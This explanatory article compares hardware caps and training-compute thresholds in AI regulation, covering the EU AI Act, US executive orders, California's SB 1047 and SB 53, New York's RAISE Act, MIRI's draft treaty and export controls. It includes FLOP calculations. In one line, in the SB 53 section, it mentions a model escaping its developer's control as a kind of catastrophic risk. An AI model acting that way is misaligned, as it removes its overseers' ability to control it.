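# Caps on AI hardware holdings versus training-compute thresholds in AI law

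## What is the difference between limiting chips and limiting training?

Laws can set numerical limits on advanced AI through training-compute thresholds or hardware caps. A training-compute threshold triggers a legal duty or prohibition when a developer uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. A hardware cap limits how much AI computing capacity anyone may hold outside supervised facilities. The EU's AI Act and California's frontier-model laws use training-compute thresholds, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked on taking office in 2025. Hardware caps appear mostly in proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The main such proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's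 paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that includes both kinds of limit.

### Speed and total work

Suppose a company has 16 AI chips and spends a week training a language model on them. The chips are a stock of hardware. Their top speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), is the same whether they are busy or switched off. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The training run is an amount of work, measured by the total number of those operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. The two units are easy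 to confuse because some writers, including Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, write FLOPS for the speed.

Training gives a model its abilities. A model consists largely of a vast set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as the model processes data. The first and usually largest stage is pre-training, which uses a large and varied collection of text or other material. In post-training, developers train the model further, for instance on examples of good answers or by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The model's training compute is the total FLOP used across these stages, although authorities disagree about whether post-training should count.

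Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. It does not change the model's parameters, and its operations do not ordinarily count as training compute, though it can use the same chips. One answer takes far fewer operations than a training run, but a popular model produces so many answers that their total compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

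Chips differ in speed, so a rule about holdings needs a common unit. MIRI's draft uses the H100-equivalent. The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia with a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The draft also states the unit in Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure in US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the agency that runs those controls, contains the definition:

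TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, at which a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The score includes a factor of 2 because that combined step is counted as two operations on datasheets. An H100 can perform 495 trillion of these steps per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

### From chips to training compute

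Speed multiplied by time gives work, so one line of arithmetic connects the two measures:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

One A100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, would perform about 1.9×10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). In real training, chips always run below peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put typical performance for language models at 20% to 60% of peak.

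The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same formula to explain how companies can work out whether the AI Act's thresholds apply to them. In one example, a small language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s, which comes to about 6.5×10²³ FLOP at half of the chips' peak speed. The total depends only on chip-hours, so 1,000 H100s running for about 15 days would produce the same figure as 16 H100s running for more than two and a half years.

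If the 16 chips in the room are H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic, which is coarser than 16-bit and about twice as fast, each has a peak of about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. At 50% of peak, the chips together perform 16 × 1.979×10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.6×10¹⁶ useful FLOP/s. A run of 10²² FLOP then takes 7.3 days and a run of 10²⁴ takes two years, as Scher and colleagues also calculate. The table extends the calculation to 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the levels in the AI Act and the 2023 executive order, and to larger clusters, assuming they work just as efficiently.

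| Size of training run | 16 H100s | 1,600 H100s | 16,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 7.3 days | 18 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years | 73 days | 7.3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 200 years | 2 years | 73 days |

Given enough time, 16 chips can complete any of these runs, so a hardware cap limits training only in combination with a time limit. The law doesn't need to set one, because developers already keep runs short. Erben and colleagues report that training a state-of-the-art model usually takes two to four months, and think it unlikely that runs will ever last more than a year. In four months, 16 H100s would perform about 1.7×10²³ FLOP, and in a year about 5×10²³, half of the 10²⁴ FLOP above which MIRI's draft prohibits training. The draft's hardware limit is 16 H100-equivalents, and MIRI relies on this arithmetic when it argues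 that a prohibited run on unmonitored chips would be "infeasibly slow". The argument is weaker for smaller runs, because the draft also requires official approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, which the same 16 chips can reach in about a week.

Two details can change these results by a factor of two, which matters if a legal limit depends on them. One is the meaning of "peak". Nvidia's specification table lists 3,958 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, double the figure above. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains that the larger number assumes sparsity, a technique that sets some of a model's parameters to zero so that the chip can skip them. Using the advertised speed in the formula would make the room appear to reach 10²² FLOP in under four days. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by specifying non-sparse performance.

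The two measures also treat bit length differently. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so an H100 scores almost the same in 8-bit arithmetic (1,979 × 8) as in 16-bit (990 × 16). For training compute, the Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and MIRI's draft doesn't discount low-precision operations either. A company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore holds the same amount of hardware under the law, but reaches any given FLOP total in half the time. On 16 chips, 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years instead of four. The extra operations are probably useful. Erben and colleagues note that 32-bit training produces only marginally better models than 16-bit training for the same number of operations. If that carries over to 8-bit, the switch nearly doubles the training that a capped cluster can do in a given time.

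The two limits also cover different activities. A company could own 100,000 chips, use them all to answer customers' questions, and never come near a training-compute threshold. A hardware cap would apply to that company from the day it assembled the cluster, because the cap is based on what the chips could do, regardless of how the company uses them.

### What a law measures and what it then does

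Legislators writing any such law have to choose what to measure and what happens above the line. They might measure a single training run, a finished model, the company behind it, a cluster of chips or the purchase of a chip. Above the line, the law can demand a report, impose safety duties, require a licence or prohibit the activity. The choice of what to measure does not determine the consequence, as a few actual and proposed rules show.

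| Rule | What it measures | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute of a model | Notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, security |
| 2023 US executive order (revoked) | Training compute of a model | Notification, results of safety tests |
| 2023 US executive order (revoked) | Speed of a computing cluster | A report |
| US export controls | TPP of a chip | A licence requirement for export |
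| MIRI's draft | Training compute of a run | Approval and monitoring, then prohibition at a higher line |
| MIRI's draft | Speed of a cluster | Confinement to declared, monitored facilities |

The AI Act and MIRI's draft both count training FLOP. A developer who passes the Act's number has tests to run and documents to file, whereas one who passes the draft's upper number has done something illegal. Cluster speed shows the same spread. The executive order asked owners of very fast clusters to report them, and MIRI's draft would bar anyone from keeping even a small one without supervision. (Their owners could keep the title to the chips and go on using them for permitted work.)

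A law can attach either a ban or a lighter duty, such as paperwork, to either chip holdings or training compute. The usual terms obscure this, because "cap" suggests a prohibition and "threshold" suggests a trigger for paperwork, which can make hardware rules seem strict by nature and training rules seem mild. Existing law attaches fairly light duties to training compute, and the best-known hardware cap comes from people who want a ban. These pairings reflect the politics of each proposal, and a legislature could reverse them.

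Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, note that an international agreement can state its limit in FLOP or in FLOP/s. In comparing eight proposals, they list thresholds that prohibit an activity separately from those that trigger licensing or monitoring. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sketches a scheme that combines both units and both kinds of threshold, with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training, a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on inference speed, and compulsory registration for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.

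A government can make a chip rule stricter or looser without changing how it measures chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China and Macau. Exporters who meet set conditions now get a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Previously, the agency presumed that it would refuse. The definition of TPP did not change.

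### Why regulators turned to compute

A regulator worried about what a model might do would rather measure its abilities than the compute used to train it. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this too, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at around 2×10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Even if they are right, the jumps still matter to a regulator concerned with whether a model can complete a dangerous task.

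By contrast, a developer can estimate training compute in advance, without reference to any chips. For most current language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, both of which the developer chooses before training starts. In another of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens needs about 7.5×10²² FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared this method with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the results differed by about 6%. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A chip's speed is known even earlier, because the manufacturer publishes it before anyone has decided what to train.

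Compute is a rough guide to danger, and people who agree on that disagree about how much the law should rely on it. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to be a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention, after which evaluations of the model should generally determine which precautions it needs. MIRI's draft bases a prohibition directly on the FLOP count, though officials can authorise exceptions. MIRI argues that evaluation comes too late, because a dangerous model must exist before anyone can test it, and governments must then control its use as well as its training. This argument is stronger the more harm one expects from the first dangerous model. If a government could detect the problem and withdraw the model, the filter is the better-targeted rule, but MIRI's researchers think there would be no opportunity to withdraw a superintelligent model.

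## What do the training-compute thresholds in existing law require?

Governments have so far used training-compute thresholds to identify models that deserve attention, much as Heim and Koessler recommend. Five measures contain such a threshold: the EU's AI Act, US Executive Order 14110, California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. None of them bans training a model above its threshold. As of December 2026, only the AI Act and SB 53 are in force. President Trump revoked the executive order, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

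### The EU's two numbers

The AI Act's thresholds apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The duties fall on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A provider based outside the EU has the same duties if it offers its model to EU customers.

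The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no compute threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn a written description into pictures or video. A model below the threshold still counts if its abilities are unusually broad, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does not count if it can only transcribe speech.

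The number comes from eight models with very roughly a billion parameters, a size that the Act's preamble associates with general ability. Their training compute ranged from 7.5×10²² to 6.5×10²³ FLOP. The largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, used the least compute. A model with 600 million parameters used 1.3×10²³ FLOP because its developers trained it on about eleven times as many tokens as the largest. The Commission chose compute partly because it reflects both model size and the amount of training data in a single figure.

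Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements.

The Act itself sets the threshold for heavier duties at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, as the European Commission publishes it, a model above this threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities counts as a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". The FLOP count is therefore evidence of a model's capabilities, which a provider can try to rebut. The capability standard rises as the best models improve, but the threshold stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission changes it.

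The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A developer who stops at 9×10²⁴ FLOP avoids the presumption but can still end up with the same duties.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

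The EU's first formal amendments to the Act, a package called the Digital Omnibus, kept the 10²⁵ presumption and the duties attached to it, as shown by the revised text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, and the most consequential of them postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

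### Notifying the Commission and disputing the label

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Providers must book chips for large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep checking, because later training may put the model above it.

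The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It might submit test results, or forecasts of them, to show that the model will be well behind the leading models. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The European Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the argument should be easier to make for a model trained with 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP than for one trained with 10²⁶.

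A provider cannot get an exception by arguing that its model is powerful but has good safeguards. The Commission will still classify the model as having systemic risk, though the provider can use the safeguards to help meet its duties. Those duties apply while the Commission is deciding. If the Commission accepts the provider's case, they end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

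A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model anyway. If the Commission designated the model on the basis of the annex, the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation.

### Which operations count in the EU

The Act's 10²⁵ threshold applies to cumulative training compute. For the EU, this settles the disagreement about whether post-training counts. Fine-tuning counts, and in general so does any computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines also cover cases that counting only the main training run would miss.

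The most important of these is synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the operations used to generate it, including any material it discarded. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP, spends 3×10²⁴ generating worked solutions to mathematics problems, keeps the best tenth of them, and fine-tunes the model with another 5×10²³. The total is 1.15×10²⁵, so the company must notify the Commission. If it could leave out the discarded solutions, the total would be 8.8×10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

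A provider that combines the parameters of several existing models into one has to add up the compute that went into each.

Providers need not count the compute used for safety tests and other evaluations, which don't improve the model, or for failed experiments that taught the staff something but didn't contribute directly to the finished model. They can also leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during post-training.

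In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate an existing one, often a larger one. The compute used to train the existing model does not count toward the new model's total. A company could train a teacher model with 10²⁶ FLOP and then a student with 5×10²⁴, and the student would fall below the threshold. However, the compute used to generate private training data for the student with the teacher would count.

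Because of the 30% margin on estimates, a provider could report 8×10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model whose true total was 1.04×10²⁵.

For models without systemic risk, including those near the 10²³ indicator, the compute count covers only operations that contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters, so it excludes the generation of synthetic data.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

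Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. The Act doesn't specify when this makes them providers. The guidelines again propose a threshold, under which a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train, the company would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

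People who modify a model often don't know how much compute was used to train the original. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission chose a share over a fixed number because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would therefore cover people who make modest changes to large models and miss people who thoroughly rebuild small ones.

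A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document the modification and cover the new data in its copyright policy and summary. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently large enough to qualify.

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. When the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the extra compute counts toward its cumulative total.

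### The duties above 10²⁵ FLOP and who enforces them

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack. These duties continue as long as the model is in use.

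The Act sets these duties in general terms, while a voluntary code of practice contains specific measures. Following the code is a simple way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Providers who decline to sign it must justify their own methods and can expect more requests for information.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market. Under Article 101 in the European Commission's edition, it can fine a provider who breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to €15 million or, if the provider's annual worldwide turnover exceeds €500 million, up to 3% of that turnover.

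The European Commission says in a note on its enforcement powers that its first choice is technical discussion with providers, and that it adds formal powers, including fines, where discussion is not enough. It also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code.

The Act's reach before a model's release is less clear. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market. The guidelines, however, count a model's lifecycle from the start of pre-training and call for risk assessment throughout. The two can plausibly be reconciled if a company planning an EU release must prepare during training, while one that trains a model purely for research has no obligations under the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

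The Act can still apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because the Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used its own unreleased model to decide on loans to EU customers would probably be covered on either ground.

### The 2023 US executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set its main training-compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and required companies only to report information. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order instructed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large, broadly capable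 models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

That description is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, so until the department set technical criteria, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, and including them stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by changing the number format. California's laws use the same wording, but the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations.

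A much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, applied to models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. These models are usually far smaller than leading language models, so the general threshold would have covered almost none of them. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

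Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of adversarial tests. A separate provision covered owners of large computing clusters. The order did not require companies to wait for an answer before starting or continuing training. It contained no penalties, although the Defense Production Act allows courts to fine or imprison people who wilfully withhold information.

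In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order therefore led to some reporting but did not create a permanent reporting system.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill used the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations but covered a model only if the computing would also have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The cost test was meant to protect smaller companies as chips became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but the $100 million figure would have changed only with inflation. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

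The bill's duties were much heavier than the order's. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. After training, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released the model or put it to commercial use if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. The bill also put duties on operators of computing clusters.

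For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that just met the cost test, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that focusing on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on where people used a model, so a large model would face strict rules even when it performed basic functions.

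The first part of this objection applies to any compute threshold, and the executive order's separate biological threshold suggests that federal officials had already recognized the problem. Newsom seems to have accepted it too, since exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which again uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 drops the cost test, so compute is the only number that identifies a covered model. But the consequences of exceeding the threshold are much lighter than under SB 1047, and *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), from the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as the stricter version.

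Between the two bills, experts whom Newsom had asked for advice published a report that emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report encouraged Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, to build the second around disclosure.

### California's current law

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A model that starts at 9×10²⁵ operations therefore crosses the threshold if its developer uses another 2×10²⁵ on post-training. The statute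 has no equivalent of the Commission's detailed list and leaves open whether generating synthetic data counts.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, so the law, unlike the AI Act, doesn't depend on a release. The company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so one that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not qualify.

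Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

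The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual gross revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. As the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the framework must cover how the developer uses recognised standards, how it sets and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how it responds to incidents. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in their transparency reports and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

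"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, including a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must still report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue per violation, compared with at least 3% under the AI Act.

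The framework requirement may matter more than the fines. If a large developer's published framework commits it to stop training when a model shows a certain dangerous ability, continuing would violate SB 53, which penalises developers for not following their own frameworks. The developer can change the framework, but must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore lets developers decide what, if anything, should halt their training.

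Unlike the Commission, California's agencies cannot change the threshold. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions each year and recommend updates, which the legislature can adopt or ignore. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents the statute as a first step that builds evidence for later regulation.

### New York, and the attempts to override state law

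New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature passed that June would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that provision and brought the law close to SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

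Federal law could still override both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress had declined to impose a moratorium on state AI laws before California enacted SB 53, as the law firm Skadden notes in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

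Members of Congress tried again in 2026 to override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also displace state laws. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block models it considers unsafe (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 seems to remain in force.

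### How near these laws come to a ban

SB 1047 came closest to a ban because it set conditions for starting to train a model and prohibited some releases, but a developer with adequate precautions could still have trained a model of any size. The European Commission's strongest power is to have a model withdrawn from the market or recalled, and Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets no upper limit on training compute.

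MIRI's draft differs from the AI Act and California's law in both its threshold and the consequences of crossing it. Its prohibition starts at a tenth of the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of California's threshold.

| Measure | What it counts | Who is bound | What follows | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10²³ FLOP, plus ability to generate language, images or video (Commission's indicator) | Providers on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
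| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative | Providers on the EU market | The duties above, plus notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | As above | As above |
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies developing or planning such models | Reports on training plans, security and test results | None in the order itself | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
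| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; for fine-tuning, 3×10²⁵ and $10 million | Developers of covered models | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework and risk assessments | $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force since 1 January 2026 |
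| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Mainly developers above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

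## Where has the law already regulated the hardware itself?

Governments have regulated AI hardware, though less directly than a cap would. The United States briefly required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, and it still requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to certain countries. Neither rule limited how many chips a US company could own domestically. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a cap, because it limited the total computing capacity that exporters could send to most foreign countries. The Trump administration abandoned it before exporters had to comply.

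### Reporting a cluster under the 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 had a hardware clause separate from its training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require a report from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed "a potential large-scale computing cluster" (Federal Register, 2023). Owners had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The clause covered individuals and organisations of every kind, whereas only companies had to report on their models. It also applied regardless of how the owner used the cluster.

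Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, a cluster had to pass a three-part test:

- The machines were in a single data centre.
- Networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through one another.
- Their theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.

The networking condition exists because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. Unconnected machines with the same total speed are far less useful for a large training run.

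About 101,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, some 6,300 times as many as the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would let people keep without supervision. At 40% of peak, such a cluster performs 4×10¹⁹ useful operations per second and reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The order's two thresholds are therefore fairly consistent, since a cluster just large enough to require reporting could complete a reportable training run in about a month.

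The test left some doubt about which clusters it covered because it did not specify a bit length. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so around 50,500 of them would reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits. Using Nvidia's advertised speed, which assumes sparsity, would halve that number. An owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued that the test covered the cluster or that it did not.

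Companies could more easily stay below the threshold by splitting their hardware between sites. A company with 135,000 H100s, 45,000 in each of three data centres, would not have had to report them under any reading of the threshold that excludes sparsity.

### The 2024 proposal to implement the order

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to fix some of these problems in September 2024. Its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), dropped the single-data-centre condition and raised the networking speed to more than 300 gigabits per second. Machines in neighbouring buildings could then count as one cluster if their connection was fast enough. A cluster with slower links, which the order would have covered, would no longer count.

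The proposal also excluded sparsity and confirmed that a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, as in TPP. It still did not specify a bit length.

Owners would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any cluster they were acquiring or planned to acquire within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. Owners with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before they could stop.

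The proposal was weaker on hardware than the order in two respects. The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, while the proposal covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, which may not include a cluster its owner has had for years. The topics BIS listed for its questions were also all about models, such as training plans, the security of model weights and test results. The list did not mention a cluster's location or capacity, though BIS could have asked about them.

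BIS said it needed the reports for national defence. It wanted to know how many US companies were developing powerful models or had the hardware to do so. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that all were well-resourced technology companies.

Revoking the order removed the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. Even if BIS had finalised the rule, a company could have bought a million H100s as long as it reported them. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act's power to collect information, so a limit on holdings would have needed another legal basis.

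### Checks on people who rent computing power

Developers can train models on chips rented from cloud companies, so the executive order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Under the interim definition, a model counted as large only if it required more than 10²⁶ operations to train and the customer trained it on a cluster that passed the three-part hardware test.

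California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required checks on domestic customers as well. It defined a computing cluster much as the order did, with the same speeds, but did not require the machines to be in one data centre. The cluster's operator would have had duties whenever a customer used enough computing resources to train a model covered by the bill.

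The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. For repeat customers, it would have had to do this again before each use. It would have kept the records for seven years and given them to the attorney general on request. It would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

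The bill set no period over which the resources had to be "sufficient to train a covered model". Renting a whole 10²⁰ FLOP/s cluster for a month would clearly qualify. A tenth of the cluster, running at 40% of peak, would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. An operator would therefore have had to decide whether to check a customer who rented that much for a few weeks and might renew.

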